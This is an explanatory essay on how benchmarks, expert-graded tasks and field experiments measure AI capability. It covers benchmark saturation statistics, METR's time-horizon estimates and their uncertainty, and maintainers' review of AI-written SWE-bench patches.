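# Benchmarks and field studies as evidence of AI capability: saturation, remaining signal and external validity

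## What do benchmarks and field studies each measure?

Researchers assess AI capability in two broad ways. Benchmarks compare AI systems on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, while field studies examine what AI changes in the work people already do. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but their tasks are more neatly defined than ordinary work, and the best systems eventually score so close to the maximum that the differences between them disappear. Field studies cover ordinary work directly, but they are slow and mostly small, and the most rigorous ones need people who will work without AI for part of the time.

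People use both benchmarks and field studies to make decisions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, notes that many leading AI developers have committed to choosing their safety precautions according to what their models can do. Employers and forecasters use the same kinds of evidence, and the results often seem to disagree. Some of the disagreement is real, but some comes from comparing measurements of different things.

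### From benchmark to deployment log

The designs run from tight control to full realism.

| Design | Who chooses the tasks | Who does the work | What researchers compare | What number comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically scored benchmark | The benchmark's builders | AI alone | AI systems with one another | Percentage of tasks passed |
| Expert-graded realistic task | Evaluators, usually from real work | AI alone | AI output with an expert's standard | Percentage that experts accept |
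| Experiment with people on set tasks | The experimenters | People, a random part of them with AI | The group with AI and the group without | Difference in time or success rate |
| Field experiment | The workers or their employer | People doing their own jobs | Work with and without AI, at random | Percentage change in time or output |
| Deployment records | The users | People, mostly with AI | Whatever the records allow, such as before and after | Usage, output counts, estimated time saved |

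The first three designs are controlled evaluations because the evaluator sets the tasks and conditions. A field experiment uses random assignment but does not control the tasks, and deployment records involve neither random assignment nor control of the tasks.

For example, the JavaScript library stdlib has a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it returned three sentences, "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!", "!" and "!". A developer fixed this bug during the trial described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). The examples of how the other four designs would treat the bug are hypothetical.

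In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues turned bugs like this into benchmark tasks. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from 12 Python projects and selected those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. A program runs the tests, and the score is the percentage of tasks where all of them pass. The original benchmark has no JavaScript, but *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists variants in other languages. In one of those, the deciding test would give the function the birthday greeting and check that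 it returns a single sentence, while older tests would check that ordinary text still splits correctly. No person needs to read the patch. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), automatic scoring is attractive because evaluating one more system takes little effort.

A patch that handles only exclamation marks might pass a narrow test, but a maintainer, one of the people who decide what enters the codebase, might still request changes. A maintainer might also request changes to a correct patch that ignores the project's conventions. METR (2026) had maintainers review SWE-bench patches without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. Because maintainers are inconsistent even about good code, METR also had them judge human fixes that the projects had already merged, and divided the AI's acceptance rate by the human rate. As a hypothetical example, if maintainers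 accepted 60% of the human fixes and 30% of the AI's, the adjusted score would be 50%.

In an experiment on set tasks, researchers would give the birthday bug to, say, sixty hired programmers and let a random half of them use AI. Since everyone has the same bug, differences between tasks cannot distort the comparison. But set tasks are artificial. Becker and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which developers wrote a very basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass. Few programmers do that kind of work regularly, and a model's training data probably included many such servers.

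In the field experiment, the developer put the bug on a list of work they already meant to do. They forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. A simulated coin flip then assigned the bug to be fixed without AI, and they recorded 24 minutes. We can't infer AI's effect from this one bug, because nobody fixed the same bug with AI for comparison. Researchers can estimate the effect only as an average over many tasks, 246 in this trial, and the coin flips make the tasks done with AI comparable to those done without it.

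In deployment records, the bug would appear as a line in the project's history, perhaps with a transcript of a session with a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs programs by itself). The records include the fix but not the time it would have taken without AI, so somebody has to estimate that. METR (2026) estimated it from the coding-agent transcripts of its own staff. METR (2026) also surveyed people, with separate questions about speed and about the value of the work. The forecast of an hour for a 24-minute job is only one case, but it suggests how rough such estimates can be.

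### How much "field" is in a field experiment

Economists already have terms for these differences. In *Field experiments* (2004), Harrison and List proposed six features that determine how closely an experiment resembles field conditions: the subjects, the information they bring, the commodity, the task or trading rules, the stakes and the surroundings. They also argued that a task that is artificial to the subject may give the experimenter less control than it appears to, so a field experiment is not just a laboratory experiment with less control.

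In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (2026), List reduces the resulting classification to three yes-or-no questions: whether the subjects come from the population of interest, whether they are in their natural environment, and whether they know they are being studied. If students write a practice web server in a computer room, the study is a laboratory experiment. If professional programmers do the same task there, it is an "artefactual" field experiment. If the programmers work on their own bugs, with real consequences, it is a "framed" field experiment, and if they also don't know they are being studied, it is a "natural" one. The boundaries are unclear enough that Harrison and List themselves could not agree whether the artefactual type was a field experiment. According to Levitt and List in *Field Experiments in Economics* (2008), they chose the name as a compromise.

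The trial with the birthday bug was a framed field experiment. The work was real, but the developers knew about the study, typically recorded their screens and received an hourly wage from METR. In a natural field experiment, a software company might silently vary which model its editor uses and compare how much work its customers finish, although it would be hard to hide taking AI away altogether.

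List writes the gap between a laboratory estimate and the effect in the undisturbed setting as a sum:

laboratory estimate − undisturbed effect = Δ(people) + Δ(environment) + Δ(awareness) + Δ(participation)

The participation term is the bias from who agrees to take part. An artefactual field experiment removes the first of the four terms, a framed one removes the first two, and a natural one removes all four. Participation bias is a particular problem for AI trials because a programmer who already uses AI every day has to give some of it up to take part, whereas a patient who joins a drug trial may gain access to a treatment.

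Even a natural field experiment measures the effect only for the people and place it covers. In List's example, a retailer that experiments on customers in Atlanta in 2026 still does not know what customers in Phoenix would do in 2030.

### Three kinds of validity

Whether a result from Atlanta also holds in Phoenix is a question of external validity, the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks, tools, settings and dates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts this and related concepts from a standard framework in social science. The trial by Becker and colleagues does not establish how AI affects programmers in general. Its participants had an average of five years' experience with their own projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. The paper warns that results could be very different for small new projects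 or for code the developer has never seen. Later tools could also produce very different results.

A study has internal validity if its comparison isolates the effect of AI from other causes. Randomisation is meant to ensure this, but participants can undermine it by not finishing the tasks they are assigned. In a later METR trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks (METR, 2026). If the abandoned tasks were the long and tedious ones, the average time recorded without AI was too short, and AI looked less useful than it was.

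A measure has construct validity if it captures the ability people take it to capture. Someone who reads a SWE-bench score as the share of real bugs a model can fix assumes that passing the tests means resolving the issue. In METR's review, maintainers rejected some patches that had passed every test, in some cases because the code did not fix the reported problem.

List argues that a research programme as a whole need not choose between internal validity, associated with benchmarks, and external validity, associated with field studies. Each is worth more when the other is present, because internal validity makes an answer reliable and external validity lets it apply to a broader question.

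### Capability, uplift and productivity

Two measurements can both be valid and measure different things. Capability in the narrow sense is what a model can do alone. Uplift is the change that access to AI causes in what people achieve, and it can be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds that organisations use the word "uplift" differently. Some use it for any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help to people with harmful aims, and OpenAI uses it for improvement from one model version to the next. An organisation's productivity is the value it produces from the labour and other resources it puts in.

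A model's capability alone does not determine uplift. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes by hand, a model succeeds with probability p, and prompting, waiting and checking take c minutes whether it succeeds or not. If the person redoes the failures by hand, the expected time with AI is c + (1 − p)T, so AI saves time only if c is less than pT. For example, suppose a model fixes the birthday bug half the time, with 20 minutes of prompting and checking. The same model then slows down a developer who needs 24 minutes by hand, to an average of 32 minutes, but helps a newcomer who needs two hours by hand, cutting the average to 80 minutes. METR (2026) says that nobody can convert its own capability measure into a speed-up without data on how long people spend prompting, waiting and checking.

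That calculation is crude because a person can give feedback on a failed attempt and get a good second one, so a model's solo score may also understate its usefulness. A tool's usefulness also doesn't show that it would score well alone, since autocomplete can speed up a typist without being able to fix a bug by itself.

Estimating productivity from uplift is harder still, because people rearrange their work. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still splits the day evenly between the two, and now writes four documents and eight pull requests. How much more productive is the engineer?

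- The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
- The new day's work would once have taken twelve hours instead of eight, a gain of 50%.
- If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

None of the figures is 100%, even though AI doubled the speed of every task it was used for. The figures differ more when the speed-up is larger. When pull requests take five hours before AI and one hour after, METR's three figures are 67%, 200% and 124%.

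When individual engineers produce more pull requests, their organisation still has to review them, and if reviewers are no faster, the work waits for review. Counting output does not solve this problem. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can increase the number of lines or pull requests by making code wordier or by encouraging people to split one job into several. An organisation may also become more productive for reasons unrelated to AI, so its accounts cannot be used to measure AI's uplift or its underlying capability.

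### Units

Time studies usually report a percentage change in task time. Becker and colleagues define it as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Speed-up is time without AI divided by time with it, or 1 ÷ (1 + S), where S is the fractional change in task time. In METR's developer trials, a 19% increase in task time is a speed-up of 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84x, and an 18% decrease is 1 ÷ 0.82, or 1.22x. METR writes the second figure as a "speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time.

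The percentage of time saved and the speed-up factor diverge as effects grow. Halving the time is a 2x speed-up, a 90% cut is 10x and a 95% cut is 20x, so the change in speed-up from an extra five percentage points can be small or large. Averaging speed-ups can also mislead. If AI makes one hour-long task twice as fast and another half as fast, the mean speed-up is 1.25x, but the two tasks together now take two and a half hours instead of two, which is 0.8x.

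The time horizon measures an AI model's capability by how long tasks take people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length t. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a falling S-shaped curve (a logistic curve in the logarithm of t) to the results: probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls off. The 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which the curve crosses one half. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the model has a predicted even chance on tasks that take a human expert two hours, though it may always solve some of them and never solve others. It does not mean that the AI runs for two hours; on tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons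 of Frontier AI Models*. METR's professionals come to each task with little or no background, like new hires, so the birthday bug would count as longer than the 24 minutes it took someone who knew the code.

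## Why do benchmarks stop telling strong models apart?

A benchmark separates two models only through tasks that one passes and the other fails, and such tasks run out as models improve. If one model passes 196 of 200 tasks and another passes 198, at most six tasks can distinguish them. Lucky guesses or faulty tests on two of those tasks could erase the difference.

### The arithmetic of a ceiling

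If a benchmark's N tasks are a random draw from all the tasks its builders might have written, and a model would pass a share p of that larger pool, then the model's score has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of √(p(1 − p)/N). This error shrinks as p approaches 100%, but the differences between strong models shrink faster. For example, halving a model's failures raises its score from 50% to 75%, but only from 98% to 99%.

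Odds are a better scale here. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a model that passes 98% of tasks has odds of 49 to 1 and one that passes 99% has odds of 99 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, doubling the odds is always the same step, about 0.69, wherever the model starts. A small change in p changes the log-odds by that change divided by p(1 − p), so the standard error converts in the same way:

standard error of the log-odds = √(p(1 − p)/N) ÷ (p(1 − p)) = 1/√(N p(1 − p))

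For a benchmark of 200 tasks, this gives:

| Pass rate | Expected failures | Standard error of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0.14 |
| 95% | 10 | 0.32 |
| 98% | 4 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 2 | 0.71 |

A model that scores 99% has about twice the odds of success of one that scores 98%, a log-odds difference of 0.70. The two models' standard errors combine to √(0.51² + 0.71²) = 0.87, so the difference is only 0.8 standard errors. The same doubling of the odds between 50% and 67% would be 3.4 standard errors, well above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Reaching that threshold would take about 1,200 tasks at 98% and 99%, compared with about 70 at 50% and 67%.

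The formula is only approximate when there are so few failures, but better statistics would not help much. Comparing the models task by task removes some noise, but if the stronger model's two failures are among the weaker model's four, the models differ on only two tasks. Running each model several times reduces the effect of chance on each task's result, but it doesn't add any tasks.

People who use the models may still notice the difference. If a job has 50 independent steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 36% of such jobs, and one that does so 99% of the time finishes about 60%.

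Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key lower the highest score a model can honestly reach. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from law to genetics. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Since 2024, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting the results.

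Errors in the answer key also compress the differences between models below the ceiling. Suppose 6.5% of the key's answers are wrong and no model ever matches a wrong one. Models that get 98% and 99% of the correctly keyed questions right will then score 91.6% and 92.6%. Their odds of answering a correctly keyed question right differ by a factor of about two, but the odds calculated from their scores differ by only 14%. Adding questions with the same error rate would make the estimate of that 14% difference more precise, but it wouldn't recover the factor of two.

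### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 text-only benchmarks, taken mostly from developers' reports on new models and from highly cited papers. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. The definition leaves out human performance because models can overtake people and still differ from one another. If the top scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may make it useful again. Akhtar and Reuel's (2026) slides on the paper give the first version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI as an example.

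To put a number on saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score on each benchmark, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high, which means first and fifth place are less than 0.6 standard errors apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

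The "nearly half" figure is not very solid, because it depends on how the standard error accounts for the number of questions in a benchmark. The benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, so to keep the largest from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark of n questions as if it had only √n. A benchmark with 200 questions therefore counts as having about 14. If the best model on it scores 67% and the fifth-best 50%, the saturation index is 0.42, which they class as moderate saturation. With all 200 questions counted, the gap would be 3.5 standard errors and the index practically zero. When they used the full n, the order of the benchmarks changed little (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five. The study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than its count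 of how many are saturated.

The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a high value can mean stagnation as well as saturation.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had a high saturation index, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although that trend alone was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which is smaller for larger tests. That smaller error is also the practical reason to build larger tests.

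Expert curation seems to slow saturation. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated their top models despite long exposure. The evidence is only suggestive, because the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were older on average.

Several common precautions made no clear difference:

- Keeping the test questions private. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks did this, so the study could have missed a real benefit.
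- Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice. With 31 benchmarks of one type and 28 of the other, at similar ages, this is a fairer test.
- Covering several languages. Multilingual benchmarks did look less saturated, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

Keeping questions private may still prevent models from memorising the answers, but it doesn't stop developers from training on similar questions or help when a test has become too easy. Akhtar and colleagues recommend making tests larger and harder, replacing questions regularly, publishing confidence intervals and setting a rule in advance for when to retire a benchmark.

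Such a rule may have to be applied within months of a test's release. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, an interactive version of its reasoning test, in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people could solve every environment and that frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

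By the definition above, ARC-AGI-3 is not saturated on the standard setup, where the two models are nearly nine points apart and both could score higher. On the adapted setup, the most favourable one, GPT-6.2 Astra's score cannot rise any further. Eight months earlier, in March, the test was too hard to be informative. The standard-error formula is symmetrical, so a test on which every model scores 1% separates models as badly as one on which they all score 99%.

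### Mastery or practice?

If a benchmark really measures an ability, a model that reaches the top score has that ability, and Akhtar and colleagues stress that this kind of saturation is real progress. But saturation might equally show that developers have become good at training for that benchmark.

Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a score supports a claim about ability only for a particular pairing of benchmark and system, so examining the benchmark alone isn't enough. Suppose two models each solve 95% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but one has seen little code of this type and the other has trained on thousands of close variants. Because of this difference in training, the first result is decent evidence of general programming competence, while the second may show only that the model is good at short, self-contained problems.

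On this view, saturation is evidence about the link between score and ability, as well as a reason to write harder questions. A test may have measured reasoning well in the models available when its builders validated it, but measure it badly after developers have spent several years optimising against it. Schmon uses MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, as examples, and proposes that benchmark papers include a "Validity Transfer Report" that makes these assumptions explicit.

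The findings of Akhtar and colleagues are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Older benchmarks were more saturated, as repeated optimisation would predict, but the same would be true if models had become more able since the benchmarks were released. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by writing new questions that test the same ability in an unfamiliar format. A model that has mastered the ability should do about as well on those, so a lower score would suggest that a model had learned the format instead.

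Faulty scoring can complicate this further on code benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions, and that scores increasingly reflected training on the projects that the bugs came from. Because the faulty tests lower scores and the training inflates them, either problem or both together could make scores plateau without any plateau in ability.

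### Time horizons postpone the problem

METR's time horizon measures capability by task length rather than percentage score, so it has no fixed maximum and can put very different models on one scale. According to Lee, GPT-3.5 could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, GPT-4 reached 4 minutes, and OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, reached 40 minutes. GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

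But METR can locate the 50% point accurately only if it has both tasks that the model usually passes and harder ones that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, the longest of which take people about 30 hours, and too few difficult tasks remained to show where its ability ended. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Its upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task, so that part of the estimate is extrapolation.

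An interval from 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even if horizons double every four months. Many people thought progress was speeding up because the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, a model only two months older. Lee notes that with an interval this wide, the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

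Unlike percentage scores, which bunch together below the maximum as they saturate, time horizons keep rising but become too uncertain to rank the models.

METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models, and the new figures mostly fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

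METR could partly avoid the problem by requiring a higher success rate. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so more of the existing tasks lie beyond it. But measuring a 99% horizon would bring back the difficulty of measuring scores near a benchmark's ceiling. METR explains that it would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

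#### Errors in the human times

Human completion times are uncertain too, because some come from a few successful attempts and others are estimates, but METR's published analysis treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the calculation, which widened the confidence intervals for individual horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

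The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor as well, and the growth rate stays the same. The measured growth rate would be wrong if the error grew with task length. For example, if METR's more skilled programmers took on the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

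METR's time-horizon model assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but METR's assumption holds fairly well outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Part of the rapid growth in past horizons may have come from models crossing this range, so anyone who extrapolates the trend should check which tasks produced it.

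Witkin, a harsher critic, argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small and, in his view, biased sample of people. The reanalysis by ErnestScribbler suggests that errors in the human times affect the length of any one horizon more than the trend, at least if all tasks have similar errors, but it doesn't address the objection about realism. METR acknowledged in its original paper that a program scores every task, that no task involves other agents, and that few tasks penalize mistakes. Longer tasks of the same kind would have the same limitations.

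### METR's November 2026 update

METR tried to address both the shortage of hard tasks and their lack of realism in a new evaluation of models' ability to help with AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. The new suite contains tasks far longer than any in the old one, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

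The update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. In April, Lee was still extrapolating from a doubling time of six or seven months, which implies three- to fourfold growth a year.

Faster progress also makes each new suite saturate sooner. If METR extended its longest tasks from 30 hours to 160 hours, models would cover the added range in less than nine months at the new rate, compared with about sixteen months at the rate Lee used.

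Timing people on such tasks is expensive. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs to attempt such a task. For the longest tasks in the new suite, METR relied on estimates of how long people would take. For some tasks in the old suite that lacked reliable human times, it had already used experts' estimates or the times people took when they checked that the task worked.

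This restores the tasks beyond the 50% point that the old suite lacked, but it makes the result depend more on judgement. If experts underestimate month-long and day-long projects by the same proportion, the estimated doubling time doesn't change. But people may well misjudge long projects more badly than short ones, which would distort the doubling time. Even an error that affected all tasks equally would change the results for individual models. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, for example, corresponds to more than four months of progress at the new rate.

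Results were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is compatible with none of the designs being useful if a design can be competent without being one that METR would use.

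Moving from clearly below the bar to borderline above it is substantial progress, but nobody can convert it into a doubling time because the grades have no unit that corresponds to hours. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The 3.6-month figure therefore describes tasks whose results are comparatively easy to check. Developers can also train models on such tasks more easily, because a program can reward each correct answer. This is a good reason to expect faster progress on these tasks than on choosing a research direction. How much faster is unclear, because the two kinds of progress aren't measured on the same scale.

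### What a new benchmark has to give up

*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes four features of the traditional benchmark: the tasks consist only of text, people can do them in a few hours, the answers are easy to grade, and human experts still do better than AI. A benchmark with all four is unlikely to stay hard for long. Epoch AI argues that giving up any one of them leaves plenty of room for new benchmarks, though doing so usually takes more time and money.

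Adding images is the easiest change to make. At a staff retreat, Epoch AI's team laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA kit, gave AI systems the manual and asked in which step each part first appeared. The best models got about 40% right, and informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. One person can build a test like this in a week. But a failure may come from poor vision instead of poor reasoning, which makes the score harder to interpret. Images also leave room for improvement only while models handle them worse than text, and Epoch AI notes that models' visual reasoning is improving quickly.

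Longer tasks bring back METR's difficulties with human times and make each run of the model more expensive. They aren't always hard, either. On GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can keep track of a very long text, Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored under 40%. Epoch AI sees more promise in long series of strategy games that require learning from one game to the next, and in large software projects such as writing a compiler as good as the ones in common use.

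Benchmarks made of tasks that people haven't managed to do aren't capped at human performance. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. Suitable problems are hard to find, and a percentage score on a handful of them wouldn't mean much, so each solution is more of a case study. Optimisation tasks give a finer measure. PostTrainBench scores how well an AI system can improve another model through further training, and the score can keep rising after the system overtakes people.

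The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an optimisation measure that METR has tried, the "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 of human work. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

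The measure isn't capped at human performance, but small gains are hard to distinguish from chance. METR also had to estimate the human cost from two contributors' recollections and an AI model's guesses, and it calls the figure very uncertain.

Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (November 2026) takes a different approach by keeping the questions easy. It introduces a test of 544 elementary prompts, such as listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and checks whether models answer them and slight variations correctly every time. This targets the difference between 98% and 99% reliability that ordinary benchmarks miss. Google is also inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, which will keep the test from becoming outdated. But a test made of questions that models fail will understate their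 reliability on everyday questions in general, so its scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they fail.

The last feature benchmarks can give up is easy grading, and doing so brings them closest to ordinary work. Epoch AI suggests evaluating AI systems with the procedures people already use to judge one another. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students', and an AI system could similarly submit papers to a conference or stories to a competition. Expert-graded evaluations, including METR's task of designing new evaluations, take this approach. Experts must spend time grading every model tested, and the result depends on which experts do the grading.

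## Can realistic tasks graded by experts fill the gap?

An evaluator can make a test more realistic while keeping control of the tasks by changing only the grader. The people who would normally judge such work decide whether it is good enough, instead of a program that checks for a fixed result. These evaluations differ mainly in how closely their tasks resemble real jobs rather than benchmark questions.

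### Maintainers in place of tests

In March 2026 METR published a study that changed little about SWE-bench Verified except the grader. METR asked four active maintainers whether they would merge patches that AI agents had already written for the benchmark's tasks. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 bug reports. The patches came from five models, the oldest an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

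METR put the patches into private copies of the projects, restored to their state when the bug was open, so the maintainers could review the patches on GitHub as they normally would. The review was imperfectly blinded because a maintainer might remember one of the 47 old human fixes that METR mixed in.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes. They judged about 85% of the fixes to be at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the inconsistency concerned finishing touches. After METR divided the models' merge rates by the 68% baseline, they were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. A little over half of the AI patches passed the tests, and the maintainers would have merged about a fifth.

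The adjustment is less certain than the gap. With 47 human fixes, the 68% baseline has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. A raw merge rate of 34% becomes 50% when divided by 68%, but would become 62% if the true baseline were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. Even at 55%, the average gap would be about 17 points. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accept some bad ones, the adjusted scores for AI are too high.

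METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 bugs. The tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of those bugs, but the sample is too small to rule out a rate of nearly one in five.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some were verbose or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of the 95 bugs (61 and 63), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models at code quality. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches, because many of the additional patches that passed had quality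 problems. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in quality, and the test score barely changed.

METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better prompting might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The 24-point gap applies to first drafts by models that are now more than a year old.

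There is much less evidence that the gap is widening. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), and the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best available when released. Forecasters who use SWE-bench scores therefore have good reason to adjust the scores downward, but little reason to adjust their growth rate.

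### Freelance projects and office tasks

The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, so even a maintainer's approval covers only a small job. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI maintain, uses whole freelance projects instead. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 projects, worth over $140,000 in total, in 23 fields including architecture, game development and video animation. According to Scale AI, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Scale AI chose freelance work because each job comes with a brief, a price and a finished product.

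In one project, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a differently cut stone, and needs a 3D model and photorealistic images of the new design. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

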